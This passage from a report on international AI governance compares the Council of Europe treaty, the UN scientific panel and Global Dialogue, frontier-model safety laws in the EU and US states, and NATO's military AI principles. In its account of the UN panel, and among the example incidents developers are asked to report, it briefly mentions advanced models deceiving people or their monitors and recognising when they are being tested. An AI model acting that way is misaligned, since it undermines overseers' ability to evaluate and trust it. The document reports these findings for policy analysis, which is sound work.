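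Defenders reply that a strict treaty with few members would have achieved less. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiations, argued that the rules had to be binding but flexible enough to suit different legal systems. At least eight EU states, including Germany, France and Spain, preferred wide membership to ambitious duties. They gave up little at home, since the AI Act already covered their companies. Defenders can also point out that the Budapest Convention's broad principles have kept it useful for 25 years, and that judges can use the AI treaty when they apply existing rights to new technology.

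The compromise on companies made sense if it brought in countries that would otherwise have stayed out, above all the United States. So far it has produced only an American signature. If Britain, Canada and Japan ratify, its defenders will have a better case. But for American companies, the realistic alternative was probably no treaty at all, so its critics overstate what negotiators gave away.

The national security exemption is harder to defend, because the United States had wanted the treaty to cover national security. The exemption mainly served to keep European governments' support. Strengthening the treaty later will also be difficult, since every party has to accept an amendment before it takes effect. A separate protocol that only willing governments join would be easier.

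### Where the norms came from and where they went

The treaty's norms came from several places. The Council of Europe started work soon after the OECD adopted its principles and more than a year before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, but it finished only after the EU had settled the Act's main terms. The treaty took its definition of an AI system from the OECD. Hoxtell traces other elements to the Act, including duties that rise with risk and supervised environments for testing new systems. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* attributes the treaty's treatment of public bodies and companies to the context in which states negotiated it.

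Governments gave different reasons for supporting the treaty. When the EU signed, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, wrote that "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global", according to Eunews. Biden's officials wanted a common position among democracies to use in their rivalry with China. Each side described the treaty as serving its own aims, so neither statement is good evidence of where the norms came from.

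There is no sign yet that the treaty has spread norms to new countries. Five of the ten non-European states that helped write it have signed. Japan signed in February 2025 and then passed an AI law that puts no binding duties on companies. Peru has not signed, but its AI law includes risk levels and bans. South Korea, Kazakhstan and Vietnam passed AI laws without having taken part in the negotiations.

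So far, the Council of Europe has worked more like a club than a global forum. It chose which outsiders could help draft the treaty, and its members will have a say in which other countries may join. The Budapest Convention started in a similar way and took about 15 years to attract many countries from Africa, Latin America and the Pacific.

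## The United Nations: the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

Any UN member can take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whereas the Council of Europe's members choose which outsiders may join its treaty. The General Assembly's Resolution 79/325 created the Dialogue and a scientific panel to inform it, but neither body can make rules for governments. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

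### What the resolution created

The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and do not represent governments. The UN Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff cannot serve. The Assembly appointed the first panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also chairs the separate International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist.

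The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alongside other UN conferences in Geneva or New York, according to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2025). Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners can take part. The agenda includes safety, gaps in capacity, human rights, open-source AI and ways to make national approaches compatible, but military AI is outside the Dialogue's remit.

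The Global Dialogue's main product is a summary by its two co-chairs, which does not bind any government. If every delegation agreed that independent experts should test advanced models before release, the co-chairs could record the agreement, but governments would still have to pass laws or negotiate a treaty elsewhere to make testing mandatory. Digital Watch's *Global AI governance and emerging regulatory approaches* describes the UN's overall work on AI as coordinating and developing shared principles, not making binding rules.

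### The panel's preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue. The panel's members wrote it in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. The panel also says that policymakers need evidence before they act but may get it too late.

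The co-chairs presented some of the findings in Geneva, according to *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' automatic transcript of the opening day. Bengio said that no known technique guarantees that an AI system will follow instructions or laws, and that in tests some advanced models had deceived people and recognised that they were being tested. Ressa said that machine translation had turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia with seven to nine million speakers. She also said that an advanced model had found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, an ability that attackers could also use.

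The panel made no policy recommendations. It worked by consensus, so Ressa called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Song Haitao, who presented the work on governance, said that the panel lacked evidence from the Global South and that nobody could yet measure well what AI rules achieve. The lack of good measurement makes it harder for governments to identify and copy the rules that work best.

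Governments mostly found support in the report for what they already believed. The Group of 77 and China, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, said it confirmed their long-standing concern that a few countries hold most of the world's computing power, data and expertise. The EU said it showed the value of independent evidence. The report had been public for less than a week, so it had little time to change positions.

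### Two days in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. Attendance figures differ. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article by three legal scholars, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, including over 60 ministers. The higher figures may count people who registered, since a UN official said at the opening that more than 4,000 people had registered.

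In their summary, the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, listed four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI could help development if countries weigh its benefits against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still decide which countries can develop and govern AI.
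- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to meet.

None of these is specific enough to copy into a law. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions of campaign groups had asked the co-chairs to name uses of AI that governments should ban or suspend, such as mass biometric surveillance, harmful social scoring and systems that make it easier to build biological weapons, but none of the four areas mentions a ban. The coalitions also complained that governments had little direct exchange with anyone else.

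UN officials used the meeting to promote their own projects. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a pledge under which companies would test any system that children can use and connect a child in distress to human help. More than 20 states had nominated centres for a new network on AI training and expertise, and Guterres promised the General Assembly recommendations for a Global Fund for AI. Three agencies also launched an expanded catalogue of the UN's AI work. It lists 623 capacity-building initiatives, but only 87 involve more than one UN body, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript of the second day.

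The Dialogue meets again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs will be the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, and the panel's next report will inform it.

### Who spoke through a bloc

The UN gave national speakers three minutes and group speakers five, and switched off the microphone when time ran out. Small delegations therefore had some reason to speak through a group. Yet most of the first 47 speakers in the government sessions spoke only for their own country.

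Five groups had a spokesperson among those 47, but only one of them, the EU, is a regional bloc. The European Commission spoke for the EU, Uruguay for the Group of 77 and China, Zambia for a Group of Friends that promotes AI capacity-building, and Senegal for the new training network. Switzerland spoke for itself and for the Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of 41 countries that campaigns for internet freedom. The EU's 27 members and the Group of 77 together make up about 160 of the UN's 193 members, so most states had a group speaking for them.

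The other 43 statements were national, counting Switzerland's. Twenty-eight came from members of four blocs: 12 from the African Union, eight from the EU, and four each from ASEAN and the Gulf Cooperation Council. Only Germany and Lesotho explicitly aligned themselves with a bloc. Lesotho endorsed the statements of the Group of 77 and of the African Group, the UN caucus of African states. Libya's representative referred to a "unified African position" without naming a text.

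No ASEAN, Arab or Caribbean group had a spokesperson among the 47. Arab states had coordinated earlier, with Saudi Arabia speaking for the Arab League at a preparatory meeting in June. The UAE aligned itself there with both the Arab League and the Group of 77 (UAE Mission to the UN, 2026).

Several governments nevertheless used their three minutes to describe what their bloc had done. Bahrain's minister mentioned adopting the Gulf ethics framework in 2025. Singapore described ASEAN's digital pact, and Thailand said it had chaired the meeting that produced ASEAN's guide on generative AI, which Singapore had initiated. Rwanda cited a declaration on AI that 49 African countries adopted in Kigali in 2025, and Ireland recommended the EU's AI Act as a valuable framework. Blocs are therefore contributing to the global forum rather than replacing it, but mostly by reporting decisions they have already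 made. None of these governments asked the Dialogue to approve or change its region's rules.

### Rights, risks and access

The group statements differ most on human rights and on what rich countries owe to poorer ones. The table draws on the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the full statement of the Group of 77 (2026) and the UN's transcripts.

| | Human rights | Safety and security | Access to technology |
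|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Bases its approach on international human rights law | Names harm to children and attacks on power grids; wants countries to share information on advanced AI quickly | Offers to share its experience of regulation; no mention of funding or technology transfer |
| Group of 77 and China | Not mentioned; supports respect for international law and safeguards against bias | Supports safe and secure AI in general terms | The main subject: funding, technology transfer, data and computing power |
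| Group of Friends on capacity-building | Not mentioned | Wants countries to share tools for assessing risk and data from safety tests | Wants help with data centres and networks; opposes unilateral economic measures |
| United States | Not mentioned | Prefers voluntary cooperation between government and companies | Wants partner countries to adopt American AI |

The legal scholars in EJIL: Talk! conclude from such statements that human rights divide governments, and that access to AI is the only recurring theme on which the Dialogue could produce commitments. They are probably right about access. ITU (2026) reports that more than 1,500 written submissions came in before the meeting, and that governments were the only kind of respondent to put capacity-building first. The Group of 77 called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". South Centre, a Geneva think tank set up by developing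 countries, uses the same phrase in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), so the two probably coordinated.

The division over human rights looks smaller in the national speeches. India, Indonesia, Qatar, Botswana, Guatemala, El Salvador and Eswatini all belong to the Group of 77, and all called for respect for human rights in their own speeches. Even Uruguay, which read out the group's statement, referred to human rights law in its own. More than 130 governments had to accept the joint text, and leaving human rights out was presumably easier than agreeing on the wording. A researcher who relied only on bloc statements would therefore underestimate how widely governments accept this norm.

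Safety was discussed in less detail than the other two subjects. The Group of Friends made the most practical proposal, on sharing test data, but did not explain who would run the tests or whether developers would have to hand over results. Indonesia's minister ended with the principle "capacity before compliance", which many poorer countries seem to share. The principle does not cover what a country should do about foreign AI systems its people already use.

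### The American position

The United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in 2024, under President Biden, and did not block Resolution 79/325 a year later. It broke more clearly with its earlier position when it voted against the panel's membership. Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president, seemed to answer such objections in Geneva when she told anyone doubting the UN's mandate to look at its Charter, which commits members to solving international problems together.

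The American representative in Geneva called voluntary cooperation between government and industry "the only AI security approach agile enough" to meet new challenges without stifling innovation. She hoped that spreading American chips, models and applications to partner countries would lead to bilateral diplomacy, and did not mention the UN before her microphone cut out. The US government is thus willing to attend but sees no role for the UN in setting rules. This limits what the Dialogue can achieve on safety, because many of the most advanced developers are American. Other governments could agree on common tests, but without American support they would have to make passing those tests a condition of market access, which most states, unlike the EU, cannot do.

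### Rival global projects

China presents itself as the UN's main supporter on AI. In *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026), its ambassador in Geneva calls the UN the "main channel" and defines digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without taking sides. But China has also proposed its own organisation. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. China's industry minister did not mention the proposal in his speech to the Dialogue, but he invited delegates to a meeting on global AI governance in Shanghai ten days later. President Xi Jinping gave the keynote there, and the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand attended, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*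 (2026).

The proposed organisation would be a global forum only if any state could join on equal terms. China would have a greater advantage as host than it has in the UN, where the United States can call a vote and small states hold most of the seats. Developing countries might accept that if China provided cheap models, training and data centres, which the Group of 77 asked for in Geneva.

In November 2026 Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, said that the country would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" to keep humans in control of AI, with independent checks and disclosure of risks. The G20 has few members, but they include the EU and the African Union, so a compact could reach many other states through these regional bodies. The G20 was quick to welcome the OECD's AI principles, but a promise to disclose incidents would place a heavier burden on governments,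 and the United States would have to agree to it.

Bahrain told the Dialogue that it was leading early work with the Riyadh-based Digital Cooperation Organisation on a study for a global AI treaty. Switzerland will host the next international AI summit in Geneva from 21 June 2027, seven weeks after the Dialogue's New York session.

### How many states take part

Each new project makes it harder for small foreign ministries to keep up. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, examined official documents up to mid-2025 and attended some of the meetings. He found that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important international work on AI. He attributes uneven involvement within the UN, where every state has a seat, to differences in interest, procedure and diplomatic capacity.

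| Initiative | States taking part, by Natorski's count |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 participants, including the EU |
| Global Partnership on AI | 29 members |
| Workshops under China's Global AI Governance Initiative | About 40 |
| Hiroshima process "Friends Group" | 54 and the EU |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | More than 60 |
| Group of Friends led by the United States and Morocco | About 70 |
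| Group of Friends led by China and Zambia | About 80 |

The two Groups of Friends grew out of rival General Assembly resolutions in 2024. Natorski finds that richer countries tend to join one and poorer countries the other. Zambia spoke in Geneva for the group that poorer countries tend to join.

The Dialogue drew at least twice as many states as any initiative in the table. Only about 30 UN members did not attend, so more than 80 of the 118 countries that had joined none of the seven initiatives in the UN advisory body's count must have been in Geneva. But sending a delegation for two days is a much smaller commitment than joining a working group. Natorski's figures also measure membership, not influence, and a ministry can add its name to a list of friends without ever sending anyone to a meeting.

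Regional bodies have the same problem. Natorski notes that the working group set up after the Santiago Declaration represented 17 states, and that Argentina, Costa Rica and many Caribbean countries were missing. Costa Rica and Spain had meanwhile led the UN negotiations that produced the panel and the Dialogue. Costa Rica, a small country with limited staff, had apparently decided that the global forum deserved its time more than the regional one.

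### Can any national rule be traced to the UN?

The panel and the Dialogue came too late to be sources of any AI law in force by July 2026, including those of South Korea, Kazakhstan and Vietnam. Governments have had only five months since then, and the co-chairs' summary contained little for them to copy.

The wording of speeches shows that the UN has some influence, though it did not originate the language. India, Ireland, Germany, the Group of 77 and the Group of Friends all used the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" in Geneva. The phrase is in the title of the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, from March 2024, but the G7 had used the same three adjectives in its Hiroshima principles the previous October. The UN thus seems to have spread the G7's phrase to states outside the group, much as ASEAN spread the OECD's principles to Brunei. However, these states have not agreed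 on a rule by using the same phrase, and governments can mean very different things by "trustworthy".

When governments gave a UN source for their national AI work, they named UNESCO. The Maldives described the readiness assessment it had completed with UNESCO, and Chad cited UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation while preparing a national strategy. UNESCO's director-general said the agency now works with more than 80 countries on AI laws, institutions and skills. These strategies and assessments reach only the lowest of the three levels of adoption.

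Too few countries are outside the UN to compare members with non-members, but the proposed fund and the training network could offer another test. If the UN helped some countries first, researchers could compare them with similar countries still waiting, and see which passed AI rules sooner and whose wording they used. Guterres has yet to persuade governments to pay for the fund. The UN is unlikely to attach rules to the money because the Group of 77 wants its members' sovereignty and policy choices respected.

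## Safety rules for the most capable AI models

In 2023, a few American companies wrote the first safety rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The UN's panel published its first report three years later. By July 2026, the EU, California, New York and Illinois had put similar duties into law.

### What the norms ask of developers

The central norm is that a developer should publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework contains capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stricter safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic tests its models for this ability before release. In May 2025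 it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold, and it added safeguards, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned.

Developers should also report serious incidents to the authorities, such as a model deceiving the staff who monitor it in a way that raises the risk of a catastrophe. They should let outside evaluators test their models and outside auditors check whether the company did what it promised in its framework.

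Capability thresholds differ from the computing thresholds, such as South Korea's, that laws use to decide which models they cover.

### Company pledges and the first two summits

In July 2023 seven American companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made eight voluntary pledges to the White House on testing, security and other matters. In September Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework with capability thresholds. On 30 October President Biden's order on AI required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the G7 issued its Hiroshima code of conduct the same day. OpenAI published its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December.

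Two days later Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, according to Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*. The declaration put no specific duties on developers. Four leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. But by late April 2024 three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute the promised access, according to Politico, as cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

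At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further by agreeing to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes "intolerable". They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine of the companies were American, two South Korean and two Emirati, and Canada, China and France had one each. The UK government later added more names, and *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the total at 20.

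Companies have kept the Seoul promises unevenly. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades AI companies, lists safety frameworks for five American developers but none for the three Chinese developers it covers. One of those three, Zhipu (now Z.ai), had signed the Seoul commitments. According to CSIS, one tracker of the commitments gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse.

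The promise not to deploy dangerous models had a partial test in April 2026. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws in software, and offered it only to vetted organisations. CSIS considers this consistent with the Seoul commitments, but notes that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to withhold the model.

### Larger summits with fewer duties

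Only ten countries and the EU joined the leaders' declaration in Seoul, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Later summits drew far more governments but asked much less of developers. The hosts also renamed the AI Safety Summit, calling it the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later.

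Ministers in Seoul had agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained none. The United States and Britain, which host or test many of the most advanced models, did not support the statement.

The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 (Fortune, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The first 88 countries and international organisations to endorse it also included Britain, Russia, Brazil and Ethiopia (The Week, *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91 (ANI, *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration*, 2026).

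Only one of the New Delhi declaration's seven pillars deals with secure and trusted AI. The others cover subjects such as access, skills and economic growth, and all the principles are voluntary, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026). The declaration has more than three times as many endorsers as Bletchley's, but it gave lawmakers less to copy than the Seoul commitments did.

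### The safety report and the testing network

The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, the evidence review that Bengio chairs. In Seoul, governments promised to support further editions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The full edition of January 2025 brought together 96 experts, and 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated members of its advisory panel. The report describes an "evidence dilemma": governments may choose useless rules if they act early, or act too late if they wait. The UN panel gave much the same warning 18 months later.

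Government testing bodies have their own network, which the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes as a way to align research, testing and guidance. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and no members are from Latin America or the Gulf.

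The American and British institutes have also dropped the word "safety" from their names, but they continue to test models. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. After Mythos, the Trump administration briefly considered making a government review compulsory, but its June 2026 order set up only a voluntary scheme.

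### From pledges to law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to test them, assess and reduce their risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The details are in a code of practice that 13 independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. In the Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), 16 of the 18 commitments applied only to models that pose systemic risk. Under the final code's safety chapter, a developer writes a safety framework, decides whether to release a model based on whether its risks are acceptable, and normally brings in outside evaluators. It can go without them if the model is similar to one already known to be safe enough, or if it cannot find qualified people.

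Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the copyright rules, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) reported that Meta refused to sign. None of China's leading developers is on the list. Nine of the original 16 Seoul companies have signed at least the safety chapter.

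Companies that don't sign the EU code of practice must show in some other way that they comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025). Signatories can expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

California's first bill on frontier models, SB 1047, would have required outside audits and a way to shut a dangerous model down. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned the California Report. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them choose their own thresholds and safeguards. The law covers roughly five to eight companies, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

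New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). CSIS gives the Illinois deadline for reporting incidents as 15 days, but Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* gives it as 72 hours.

| | EU code, safety chapter | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
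|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary way to meet duties that have applied since August 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Takes effect in January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
| Main duties cover | Models normally from 10²⁵ training operations | Developers with models above 10²⁶ operations and revenue over $500 million | Same as California | Developers with revenue over $500 million and models above a computing threshold |
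| Safety framework | Required; goes to the AI Office | Must publish | Must publish | Must publish |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 15 days or 72 hours (accounts differ) |
| Outside checks | Evaluators normally test the model | None required; must disclose any use of evaluators | None required | Yearly audit of compliance |
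| Highest fine | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Companies have resisted audit requirements more than any other norm. California's legislators removed one from SB 53 and lowered the bill's maximum fine from $10 million, both to reduce opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). New York's legislators dropped a similar requirement. Illinois kept its audit requirement, which has no equivalent in the other two states, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

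The laws also differ in the harms they cover. The American ones focus on catastrophes, which in California means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The EU's code also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

### Who copied whom

California's legislators cited both the EU's rules and companies' existing safety practices. The committee's analysis of SB 53 names SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the California Report as inspirations. The law's findings, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), state that major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice". A press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, says the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments". Neither the findings nor the press release mentions Seoul,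 but the California Report discusses the Seoul commitments alongside the G7's code and the AI Act. It also advises California to harmonise its rules with existing ones where appropriate.

The law's wording also suggests that it drew on international sources. Its findings warn of "hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control", almost exactly the phrase the California Report uses to summarise the International AI Safety Report. The law's definition of an AI model includes "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments", phrases found in both the OECD's definition and the AI Act's. But its description of a system that "varies in its level of autonomy" is closer to the OECD's wording.

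The Seoul text was itself partly copied from the White House pledges of 2023. It lists eight best practices, from attacking one's own models to find weaknesses to using AI on the world's greatest challenges, in the same order and nearly the same words as the pledges. All seven companies that made those pledges also signed in Seoul.

The evidence from Brussels is less direct. The AI Act requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it helps draw up codes, but does not name any. The Act's four duties do not include a safety framework. The code added that requirement in 2025, after companies had been writing frameworks for almost two years and 16 of them had promised in Seoul to publish one. CSIS cites Oxford researchers who found that company frameworks closely matched the code's safety measures.

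CSIS concludes that the rules evolved together and that the Brussels effect probably does not explain their similarity. It points to people who worked on several of them. Bengio supported SB 1047 and then led the code's working group on reducing technical risks. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani helped write both the code and the California Report. The same few companies also lobbied in each jurisdiction.

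CSIS may understate the EU's part, since it wants Washington to accept the state laws and tells the government not to see them as imported European rules. The California committee did credit the AI Act when discussing which models to cover, but the legislators then chose the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations over the EU's 10²⁵.

In August 2025 OpenAI tried to connect the two systems directly by asking Newsom to treat developers that sign the EU's code as compliant with California's rules, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. The legislature did not agree, and SB 53 allows only federal rules to stand in for the state's, and only on incident reporting.

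Copying between the states is easier to show. Illinois modelled much of its law on California's and New York's, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). CSIS thinks California's SB 53 set the template, because New York quickly brought its final text closer to it.

### Hosts, testers and the EU as enforcer

A few companies, and the governments that host them or test their models, therefore wrote most of the shared content. Regional bodies other than the EU contributed little, and the UN's main contribution was to nominate an adviser for the safety report.

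Comparing countries gives some support to this account. South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit and is home to two of the companies that signed there, has a law with safety duties for large models. Kazakhstan and Peru, which have no frontier developers, have general AI laws without duties specific to large models. ASEAN's guide on generative AI left the subject for later. Japan is an exception. It launched the G7's code and belongs to the testing network but places no binding duties on companies.

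The account is weaker on enforcement. SB 53 requires a company to keep to its own framework, but Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check compliance. The group expects enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1 million for a violation in California and up to $600 million in the EU.

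The EU's rules also apply to companies that refused the code, and they cover more models than the American laws do. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI had identified three models above 10²⁶ operations by May 2026, and about 15 between that and the EU's threshold. Many developers keep their operation counts secret, so the true numbers are probably higher.

The AI Office's power to fine these developers is too new for anyone to judge its effect. A company effect is more plausible here than for hiring software, because a developer usually trains one model and sells it in many countries. If the AI Office made a company test a model more thoroughly, the results would matter to users everywhere. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine similarly calls the three American state laws a de facto national standard in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A company could still confine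 some safeguards to Europe, such as filters on what a chatbot will answer.

### Countries with no frontier developer

Most governments have no special access to the companies' safety information. Under the Seoul commitments, companies give trusted actors details that they cannot make public. These actors include the companies' "home governments", meaning those of the countries where they are headquartered. The original 16 companies were headquartered in only six countries. Britain was not one of them, but it gained some access by setting up an institute with the staff to test models.

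Incident reports will not automatically reach other countries either. California's emergency office can pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies, but the law does not mention foreign governments. From January 2027 the office will produce a yearly summary without company names. If criminals used a model to attack a hospital in Nairobi, Kenya's government might have to rely on the developer or the press to learn of a similar attack in Los Angeles.

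Home governments can also restrict access to the models themselves. According to CSIS, the US government issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model.

Countries without a developer still benefit from some of these rules. Anyone can read the frameworks and transparency reports that California requires, whereas the EU's disclosures go privately to a regulator, as Wiener's office points out. But California's documents deal mainly with catastrophic risks and are unlikely to show whether a model mistranslates medical terms in Tigrinya, one of the dangers Ressa described in Geneva.

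Governments could test for such problems themselves. Kenya could learn the methods through its place in the network, and the ASEAN AI Safety Network or the African Union's proposed centre of excellence could help neighbouring countries share the cost. Testers can examine a model's answers in Tigrinya or Thai once it is on sale. To find a dangerous capability before release, they would need the developer's cooperation, which developers have so far given mainly to the American and British institutes.

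## Military AI: alliances, regional conferences and arms talks

The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty both exclude defence, and the UN's Global Dialogue has no mandate to discuss military AI. Governments have instead made rules for it in NATO, at summits of selected states and in arms control talks under the UN.

Allies need common rules because their forces act on each other's information. If a Dutch drone identifies a vehicle as a probable missile launcher and sends its position to a Romanian artillery unit, the Romanian commander has to know what the software was tested on, how often it mistakes a lorry for a launcher and who answers for a mistake. Rivals have an incentive to avoid such rules, because an army that accepts limits may lose to one that does not.

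### NATO's six principles

NATO is a club rather than a regional bloc, since its 32 members are spread across Europe and North America. Its defence ministers adopted an AI strategy in October 2021 with six principles of responsible use. Much of the wording is the same as in the five principles the US Department of Defense published in February 2020.

| NATO, 2021 | What it asks | US Department of Defense, 2020 |
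|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Follow national and international law, including the laws of war | No separate principle |
| Responsibility and accountability | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care"; a person is always responsible | "Responsible", with the same phrase |
| Explainability and traceability | People can understand a system and review how it works | "Traceable" |
| Reliability | "Explicit, well-defined use cases", with testing throughout the system's life | "Reliable", with almost the same phrase |
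| Governability | Staff can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off | "Governable", in nearly the same words |
| Bias mitigation | Minimise unintended bias in systems and data | "Equitable" |

NATO's strategy traces the principles to the alliance's long-standing legal and ethical commitments. That explains the lawfulness principle, but the wording of the others suggests they came from the United States. The principles don't ban any weapon or require a person to approve each strike. The governability principle calls for "appropriate" interaction between people and machines, and each government decides what is appropriate.

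NATO has two main ways to carry its six AI principles to its members. One is the standardisation agreement, a common technical or procedural standard that each member ratifies and then writes into its own military rules. The other is the Data and AI Review Board, set up in 2022, which was supposed to produce a certification standard by the end of 2023 so that project teams could check their systems against the principles. The revised strategy of July 2024 kept all six principles, put more emphasis on generative AI and AI-made disinformation, and called for an alliance-wide network for testing AI systems.

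NATO can also spread norms through procurement. In March 2025 a NATO agency bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence data and helps staff find targets, for the alliance's operational command. NATO can write testing requirements into such contracts. But members buy most of their weapons themselves under national rules, and some had their own AI principles. Britain's, published in June 2022, are similar to NATO's but use five different headings.

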